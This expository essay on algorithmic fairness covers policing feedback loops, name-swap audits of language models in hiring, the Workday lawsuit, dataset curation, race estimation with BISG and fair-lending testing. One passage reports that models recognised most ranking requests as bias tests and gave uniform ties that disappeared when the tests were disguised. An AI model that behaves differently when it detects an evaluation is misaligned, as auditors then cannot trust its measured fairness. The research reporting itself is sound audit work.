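Once a system is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If developers retrain the model on those records, they create a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions shape its next training data. The best-known example is software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records.

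*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A single officer patrols two neighbourhoods, East and West. The urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in East and a black ball for each crime recorded in West.

1. Each morning, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and puts the ball back.
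2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
3. The next morning, it draws from the updated urn.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either neighbourhood, and the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to East 60% of the time at first, so we can expect 60% of new records to come from there, and the system has no tendency to correct its initial estimate. If the urn instead starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in East is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time, one neighbourhood ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime.

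Now suppose the chance is 10% in East and 11% in West. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, so the officer should go to West 52% of the time. But when West has 60% of the balls, 62% of new records come from there, because the officer visits it more often and finds slightly more crime per visit. West's share of new records is always higher than its share of the balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the department will eventually send every patrol to West, however small the difference in crime.

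This process can be slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, West's share would typically take about 370 years to reach 60%. It grows faster when there are more patrols, or when the system discards old records, as real systems do.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives West 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, or when residents report few of the crimes.

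### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some records of discovered crimes. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. The more often the officer visits a neighbourhood, the smaller the share of its records the department keeps.

Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in East and 100 in West, with the same crime rates as before. The 900 days in East produce 90 records, of which the department keeps a tenth, or 9. The 100 days in West produce 11 records, of which it keeps nine-tenths, or 9.9. The records it keeps are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates. This method is a version of the weighting that corrects selective labels, and it has the same weakness, because a neighbourhood that gets no patrols produces no records to keep. It also wastes data,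 since the department uses only about 19 of the 101 records.

The correction removes only the effect of how often officers visit. If officers discovered twice as many offences per visit in East because they searched more people there, the corrected system's estimate of crime in East would be twice as high. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true rates.

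### The Oakland simulations

The urn model was a response to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other departments used. PredPol treats crimes rather like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area and the increase fades with time. It uses no information about who lives there.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. As Ensign and colleagues describe the study, the program's input was the city's past crime records. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac created a synthetic population of likely drug users from public-health data. When extra patrols led to extra discoveries, PredPol's predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and repeatedly sent police back to the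 same neighbourhoods.

Ensign and colleagues used these data to test the urn model. They compared the region with the most recorded incidents (609) to the region with the second most (379) and to a randomly chosen region (7). They removed 1% of the simulated urn's balls each day to imitate a program that discards old records. The last row of the table follows from their formula.

| Share belonging to the top region | Against the second region | Against the random region |
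|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 62% | 99% |
| Estimated drug use | 57% | 61% |
| Patrols in the long run, discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols in the long run, discovered and reported crimes counted equally | 60% | 66% |

With the correction, the simulated patrols settled near the shares of estimated drug use. Ensign and colleagues then simulated PredPol itself, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of records. Its allocations varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated noisily around the right shares with it.

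The most striking contrast in the table, between 99% of recorded incidents and 61% of estimated drug use, was in the data before the simulation began, so the loop did not cause it. The contrast suggests that the records were a poor guide to drug use, but the estimate is also uncertain because it applies survey results to neighbourhoods using a synthetic population.

### From simulation to practice

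One objection to these studies is that they only simulate the loop. The simulated officer always goes where the program says and discovers crimes at a fixed rate, whereas real commanders can overrule the software and residents may report crime differently when patrols change. The simulations show that the mechanism works under stated conditions, but not how strong it is in any particular police force. To measure a loop in a real city, researchers would need an estimate of crime that does not depend on the police, both before and after the software was introduced.

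A loop can form only if people act on the system's output and their actions change what enters the records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites field studies from other areas that tested separate parts of this process. In a large pilot study, caseworkers with access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers mostly ignored it, so its recommendations could have little effect on later records. Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out seems to have had little or no effect on their success. But in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

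A success like Georgia State's can bias the next model in the opposite direction from the policing example. Suppose 40% of students with poor first-term grades would graduate without help, and advising raises this to 47%. A model retrained on the later records would underestimate these students' risk of not graduating without help, and might recommend help for fewer of them. The university can reduce this error by recording who received advising, so that developers can estimate the graduation rate without it. But if every student with poor grades gets help, the records contain no unadvised students from whom to estimate that rate.

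## Language models whose training data the deploying organisation cannot inspect

An employer that screens job applicants with a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, cannot inspect the data the model was trained on, whereas a bank that trains its own model can check its loan files for missing groups and doubtful labels. The employer sends the model a job posting, a résumé and written instructions, called a prompt, and gets back a score, a ranking, or a yes or no. The employer's past decisions may have no influence on this output. Amazon's recruiting tool, by contrast, learned from résumés the company had received.

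A language model acquires its associations in two stages. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. If some names tend to appear alongside better-paid jobs in that text, the model can predict it better by reproducing the pattern. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which can weaken, strengthen or reverse an association.

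Developers rarely publish the data from either stage. Even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually come without it. The employer therefore cannot count the cases from each group, check the labels or reweight the data. The data may not even have labels in the earlier sense, since nobody recorded whether the people mentioned on the web were good at their jobs. The employer can still test how the model responds to applications.

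### Sending one application under two names

The usual test comes from experiments on human recruiters. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. The applications in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in the name. The model saw one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

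Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black applicant did, and N the number of all pairs, then

gap = (b − c)/N

GPT-3.5's results favoured the white name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs (b) and the other name in 443 (c), a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. In the remaining 94% of pairs, the name made no difference.

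A model can have a small average gap between groups and still give different answers within many pairs of applicants. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs (15%). These figures imply that it approved only the Black applicant in about 2,183 pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but one applicant in each of these pairs still missed an interview.

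Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The name on the résumé hardly affected the facts in the summary, but it did affect the evaluative wording, mostly in extreme cases. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the effects went in both directions, so an audit that compares only group averages might miss them.

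### Results that point in different directions

The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, that Gao and colleagues found for five of their models. A positive number means that the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
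| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured white or male applicants. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for sex when they tested salary estimates in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version. Differences between ethnic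 groups were less consistent.

These versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés included words such as "decisive" and the women's included words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. To separate the two effects, the researchers also tested 300 of the résumés with men's names and women's wording, and the reverse. The men's wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role that they tested. The men's names, titles and pronouns raised it detectably in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The headline figures therefore overstate the effect of a man's name alone.

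Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had almost no effect on models' responses. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the shares shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points.

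Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their result is therefore good evidence against large effects of names in these models, but weaker evidence against small ones.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the largest gaps, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

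### Explaining the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. A DeepSeek model favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, and another favoured men when Keita and colleagues asked it for a salary. The same model could show both biases. Women earn less than men on average, so a model that has learned this from its training text may forecast a lower salary for a woman even if it rates her application more highly than a man's. The forecast might be accurate, but an employer that used it to set pay would carry the existing gap into the new employee's salary.

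The prompt also affects the gap in interview rates, perhaps because it changes how many applicants are close to the cut-off. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and adds one point for a woman's name. If 1% of men fall short of the cut-off by less than a point, women's names raise the interview rate by 1 percentage point. If the employer moves the cut-off so that 8% of men fall just short, the gap grows to 8 percentage points, although the model still adds only one point to each woman's score. Karvonen and Marks's instruction to be selective may have had this effect.

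Differences between models explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black applicants by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model but averaged over five models, so a gap of that size in one model would move the average by only about 0.2 points, which their test could easily have missed. They also used just 12 different résumés for hiring, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings.

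The format of an audit can also determine its result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank one résumé under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. These ties were weak evidence of fairness, because the models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers varied the quality of the four applications to make the comparison less obvious, the ties disappeared, and the models described only 2% of these requests as bias tests.

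In those rankings, a candidate gained 0.11 positions just from being listed first. This was about as large as any effect of race or sex, so an employer that lists applicants in a fixed order may introduce unfairness unrelated to the training data.

### What a name cannot reveal about the training data

A name-swap audit can show that changing the name changes a model's answer, but not where the model learned to respond that way. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for white names from its pretraining text, and that post-training later reversed this preference in other models and then brought some of them closer to neutrality. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, where the gap went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But these models differ in many ways besides post-training, and the 2023 figure comes from a single model. Auditing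 the same model before and after post-training would be a better test, and this is possible for some open-weight models.

A null result also does not mean that the training data contained no bias. Names are a weak signal, and they also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's test applications, acknowledges that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues meant to signal the same group can have different effects. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, a bias that an audit that varied only names would not detect.

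Comparing two names also does not show how the model would rate an application with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added this control and found that some models lowered their ratings when a name appeared and others raised them. One version of Gemini rated Black, Hispanic and white applicants lower than unnamed ones on one of the weaker résumés, and one version of Claude rated all three groups higher on two stronger ones. If adding any name changes the score, a gap between two groups does not show which group the model treats unusually.

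Most importantly, a model can treat names equally and still pick poor candidates. A model that chose at random would pass every audit described here. To judge the model's choices, the employer needs evidence of how applicants perform, and it has this only for people it hired.

### Comparing the remedies

Removing names before the model reads the résumés is the simplest remedy, but it helps less than one might expect, for the same reason that deleting a protected attribute does. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural markers. The models tended to rank eight groups in a similar order. Their agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, depending on the task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This suggests that the models share some associations, but the measure compares only the order of the groups, not the size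 of the gaps between them.

Employers can also tell the model to ignore race and sex. Such instructions work in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that they failed once the prompt included realistic details, leaving gaps of up to 12 points. Keita and colleagues tried a related approach, with a prompt describing a senior expert who had fairness training and used a standard method for assessing salaries. This narrowed the gap between men and women in some models, widened it in others, and removed it in none. Employers that rely on an instruction therefore need to test it with the full prompt they plan to use.

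The evidence on further training is less direct. If Gao and colleagues are right, post-training can change a model's behaviour substantially but can also overcorrect, and the developer rather than the employer usually decides how large the correction is. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own past decisions can bring back the prejudices in those decisions.

Editing the model's internal representations has the best measured results in realistic settings. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks's method works roughly as follows:

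1. Compare the activations for texts that differ only in race or sex, and find the direction in which they differ.
2. While the model reads a real application, measure how far its activations lie along that direction.
3. Move them to the same neutral point for every applicant and leave everything else unchanged.

For example, if women's applications average +2 along this direction and men's average −2, the method sets both to 0. In the realistic tests, this reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all, with little loss in the models' general performance.

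This remedy requires access to the model's activations, so an employer can apply it to an open-weight model it runs itself but not to one it can only reach through another company's service. Developers also have to choose which attributes to neutralise, and a model edited for race and sex could still mark down older applicants or people with gaps in their employment.

### The case against Workday

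Many employers buy screening software from a vendor, and a US court is considering whether the vendor can be liable if that software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the vendor Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its tools and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. As with language models bought from a vendor, the organisations that use the system are separate from the one that trained it, though the case is not specifically about language models.

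The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Workday disputes this and told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if true, this would not settle the case. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but the remaining claims concern disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group.

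Her main rulings so far concern which claims can proceed:

- In July 2024 she held that the plaintiffs had plausibly described Workday as an agent of the employers, so anti-discrimination law could apply to it directly (Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reports the decision).
- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs only had to meet a low bar at this stage.
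- In March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal.
- In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, as well as a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in employment. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

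No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

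Workday argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because rejection is the usual result of a job application and people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected. It would be more useful to compare the share of applicants from each group who advanced with and without the feature. The plaintiffs' expert did not make this comparison for age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained through the lawsuit did not include applicants' ages.

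## What stops developers from collecting better data

Many developers do not know the protected attributes of the people they need to compare, a problem the plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case also faced. Even with this information, developers would have to decide what a better dataset should contain and find the money to build it.

Between November 2023 and March 2024, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair, for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024). The interviewees worked in universities and companies, mainly on images and text, and the sample leaned towards North America and Europe. The study is therefore better evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist than of how often a bank or hospital meets each one.

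### Deciding what the data should represent

Nearly all the curators said that fairness depends on context. One noted that race works differently in South Asia than in America, so a dataset balanced by American racial categories may achieve little there.

Curators also have to choose which kinds of balance to give up. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations that need data, as in the COMPAS data, and one curator concluded that fixing one kind of diversity means losing another. Another curator raised the conflict of standards described earlier, doubting that balance was the right aim because the world where a model will be used is not balanced.

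Nobody can check billions of images by hand, but one curator doubted that developers would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some curators therefore built small datasets for testing models and left the training data to others.

### Finding and paying people

Data about some people is much easier to find than data about others. One curator found plenty of web images from India, Japan and the United States but few from Africa and the Middle East. Another wanted photographs from very small regions, which could have required giving people smartphones and hiring local staff. A third spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. The most useful records often belong to hospitals or private companies that do not share them. The curators who discussed synthetic data did not think it would solve these problems, for the reasons given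 earlier.

Expert labels are expensive too. One curator offered doctors $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still had trouble recruiting them. Many curators hire workers through outside vendors, some of which keep workers' pay and personal details confidential. Curators who use these vendors cannot confirm that the workers earn a fair wage or find out whether their backgrounds have influenced the labels.

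Sony AI built FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), published in *Nature* in 2025, despite these obstacles. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. They gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their consent later. They also reported their own ancestry and age, so nobody had to judge these from a photograph, as Buolamwini and Gebru's dermatologist did with skin type.

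FHIBE is for evaluating models, not training them, and it is small even for evaluation, with an average of about 24 people per country. If a program made no mistakes on 24 people, its true error rate for people like them could still be as high as 12%. The dataset is therefore more useful for comparing broad groups than individual countries. It also cannot replace local records, because photographs collected with consent don't show who repays a loan or needs medical care.

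### Choosing categories and labels

Once curators have found people to include, they have to sort them into categories. Zhao and colleagues report that curators often used categories they thought were wrong, because the existing data or the conventions of their field left little choice. Two curators mentioned medical data that record gender only as male or female. Another treated "Asia" as a single region while acknowledging how varied it is. Finer categories would be more accurate, but the data would take longer to collect and each category would contain fewer cases.

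Labels can also depend on who assigns them. One curator got much better labels for building styles when a local expert looked at the pictures. But recruiting a varied group of labellers is difficult, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask them for the relevant personal details.

The usual quality checks can remove the variety that a curator has paid for. Suppose ten people rate whether a message is insulting, and only the three who belong to the group it mentions say yes. A majority vote records the message as harmless, and if this happens with every such message, the group's view disappears from the dataset. The three ratings would also count as error in measures of agreement among raters, and reviewers of academic papers often expect high agreement. Filters for "good" English have a similar effect when they discard text in African-American or Hispanic-American vernacular.

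Curators cannot easily prove that their efforts to reduce bias have worked. One curator, for example, built a geographically diverse dataset but had no fair dataset to compare it with.

### Releasing and maintaining a dataset

A dataset can become less balanced after its release. To avoid breaching copyright, some curators publish only the web addresses of images, and those links can stop working. If a dataset starts with 1,000 images from each of two countries, and 10% of the links for one country and 40% for the other stop working, 900 images remain from the first and 600 from the second. The curator then has to find replacements that match the lost images. Publishing the images avoids this problem but increases the legal risk. One curator worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release.

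Maintaining a dataset costs money every year, and researchers gain little from it. The curators said that their field values new models more than new data, and one called data a "second-class citizen". Companies have similar priorities. One curator described clients who saw no reason to improve a system for the last 1% of their customers when it worked for the other 99%. Few curators knew of the existing guidelines for building fair datasets, partly because the guidelines often appear outside machine-learning venues.

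Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders pay for maintenance and that researchers get credit for it. This seems sensible, but it would not help a developer who cannot tell which group each person in the data belongs to.

### When the protected attribute is missing

All the comparisons of error rates in the earlier sections require knowing each person's group. A bank that does not record race cannot count how many creditworthy Black applicants it rejects. The bank needs this count even if its model does not use race.

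Demographic information is often missing because people choose not to give it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. These members are also unlikely to be typical of the rest. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some applicants withhold their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex, because they fear discrimination. If so, the data are most likely to be missing where they are most needed to detect bias.

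The law can also be an obstacle. US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but for other loans the federal rule generally forbids lenders from asking, with an exception for those testing themselves for discrimination. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write that lenders are generally barred from collecting this data, while Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, write that lenders have the option. The exception makes the two statements compatible. In practice, lenders estimate race instead of asking, and few seem to use the exception.

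### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in area g. The sum in the denominator covers all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

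Suppose a country has 1 million Black residents, 6 million white residents and nobody else. Of the people who share an applicant's surname, 40% are Black. Her area has 4,000 Black residents (0.4% of the country's Black residents) and 6,000 white residents (0.1% of its white residents).

- For "Black", the product is 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016.
- For "white", it is 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006.
- The probability that she is Black is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0006), or 73%.

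Black people make up 14% of the country, but 40% of the people with her surname and 40% of her neighbours. Her surname and her address therefore each make it more likely that she is Black, and together they raise the probability above 40%.

The formula treats surname and address as unrelated within each racial group. If relatives with the same surname live near each other, the two are related, and the address adds less information than the formula implies.

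An auditor can use the result to count the applicant either as Black, her most likely group, or as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. US regulators relied on estimated race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support cases with so much at stake.

### How estimated race distorts an audit

Xin and colleagues tested the first approach on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They assigned each voter to the most likely group with a version of BISG that also uses first names. They then matched each voter with the average monthly car-insurance premium for their age, sex and ZIP code, and compared the premium gaps between groups based on stated race with those based on estimated race.

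The estimates were right for 81% of voters. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black. Xin and colleagues describe this as the accuracy for Black voters, but in their data the method identified only 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them white.

The table shows how much more each group paid than white drivers, in dollars a month.

| Group | Stated race | Estimated race, if errors only mixed the groups | Estimated race, actual result |
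|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows what would happen if everyone paid the average for their true group. About 22% of the people labelled Black were white, and 11% of those labelled white were Black, so the labelled groups are more alike than the real ones. Those labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true white average, and those labelled white would pay $0.37 more. An auditor would therefore find a gap of $1.71, about a third smaller than the real one.

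But using estimated race overstated the gap for Black drivers by 29%. This can happen because the errors are not random. The method uses addresses, so it tends to classify people in mostly Black areas as Black and people in mostly white areas as white. If premiums also differ between those areas, the estimated racial gap includes some of the gap between areas. After adjusting for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each area, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

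These premiums may exaggerate the second kind of error. They are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, so they vary only with age, sex and ZIP code, and ZIP code is also used to estimate race. Real prices depend on many other things. Still, earlier studies of mortgages also found errors in both directions, so an auditor who relies on estimated race cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

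### Calculating a range instead

Developers can avoid estimating anyone's race by combining totals from two sources. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' occupations but not their ethnicity, and a census that records both. The bank can look for every combination of the data that fits both sources and calculate the disparity in each.

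Suppose 100 office workers and 100 manual workers apply for loans, and the bank approves 80 of the office workers and 40 of the manual workers. The census suggests that 70 of the office workers and 30 of the manual workers belong to ethnic group A, and the rest to group B. If ethnicity makes no difference to approval within an occupation, the bank approves 68% of group A and 52% of group B, a gap of 16 percentage points.

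Without that assumption, the gap could be anything from 80 points in favour of group A to 20 points in favour of group B. The bank may have approved everyone in group A and only 20 people in group B, or 50 in group A and 70 in group B.

In 25,000 simulated cases, the range that Ramineni and colleagues calculated always contained the true value. The average of the possible values was close to the truth across all cases combined, but it was typically off by about 15 percentage points in a single case. Ramineni and colleagues used only three yes-or-no facts, and the calculation quickly becomes harder as more are added. The method can prove that a gap exists if the whole range lies on one side of zero, but often it will not show whether there is one.

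A better alternative may be to collect the protected attribute for only some people. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data and hid race and sex during training, but kept them for testing the models. This changed the method the audit recommended in 37% of cases. Rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 54%, but the rerun also drew different data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that developers can tolerate gaps in the protected attribute during training more easily than the 37% alone would imply, provided they have reliable information for testing.

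### The privacy objection

Even a partial record of race can harm the people in it. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone might identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or that the company holding the data might later use it for another purpose, including discrimination. They add that holding such data can also bring the company legal trouble and reduce its users' trust. The harms fall hardest on the groups that the measurement is supposed to protect, and they grow with the amount of data and how long the company keeps it.

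One reply is that a company which never measures disparities cannot find or correct them. This does not answer the objection, because it gives a reason to measure but not a reason to keep a file of everyone's race. The stronger reply is technical. LinkedIn, where Osoba and colleagues work, measures disparities without keeping such a file:

1. One team uses BISG and members' own answers to calculate the probability that each member belongs to each racial group. It encrypts the results and deletes the originals.
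2. The team that runs the product encrypts the scores and outcomes of the system under test. Its encryption allows others to add up the numbers without reading them.
3. The first team matches the two sets of records through encrypted member numbers, then discards those numbers. It calculates a total for each group, in which a member with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black member.
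4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

As extra protection for members' own answers, the first team randomly changes about one in 19 before using them, so nobody can be certain what a particular member said.

This system works, but testing it took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable system run by a single team. LinkedIn also leaves out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. LinkedIn found no statistically significant racial disparities in two of its ranking systems, but its criterion was lenient. It reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant.

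Encryption does more to prevent leaks than to address the objection of members who do not want the company to guess their race at all. It also does not correct BISG's errors. Xin and colleagues mention another option, in which a trusted outside organisation holds people's stated race and runs the tests without passing individual records to the company. This would avoid guesswork, but people would still have to agree to give the information.

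### What fair lending teams have solved

US lenders have worked under anti-discrimination law for about 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors to find out how these lenders test their models.

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and nearly all believed that they had to test their models. Lenders typically start by ranking models by how directly they affect customers, and staff then review the features. Some institutions sort features into red, yellow and green lists, where red features may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis and green ones have a clear connection to credit.

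The riskiest models also go through a test for disparate impact. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the loan example at the start, this is 48% / 70%, or 0.69. If the gap is too large, many lenders look for a model that predicts about as well with less disparity.

Lenders' search for fairer models is often limited. Most interviewees described removing one feature at a time and retraining the model, a method that several considered inadequate for modern systems. A few lenders instead train thousands of models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in AUC. The business side, not the fair lending team, makes the final decision.

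Lenders also restrict who can see the data. US law forbids both disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected attribute, and unjustified disparate impact. Many lenders fear that using race to reduce a disparity would itself count as disparate treatment, so they don't let model developers see demographic data or even test results. One engineer said developers were told to change a model but not told what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, so that they can't work out the demographic data from repeated results.

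Some tests cannot detect the biases described in earlier sections. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if its predictions do not widen the gap between groups. A model that reproduced historical bias would pass this test. Most testing covers only race and sex, because regulators have not asked for more and lenders lack data on attributes such as disability.

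Regulators' acceptance of BISG allowed lenders to test for racial disparities without asking about race, but it also gave them a reason not to collect better data. The interviews may make the industry look better than it is, since they did not include smaller lenders and interviewees may have been reluctant to admit failures.

### Weaker incentives in the United States

Lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly, whether or not anyone had complained. One bank lawyer said that the team worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Another lawyer pointed out that testing that the law doesn't require can increase a company's risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it.

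The federal government has since removed much of this pressure. An executive order suggested that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises many lenders, stopped bringing cases based only on statistics, then removed disparate-impact liability from its rule on equal credit.

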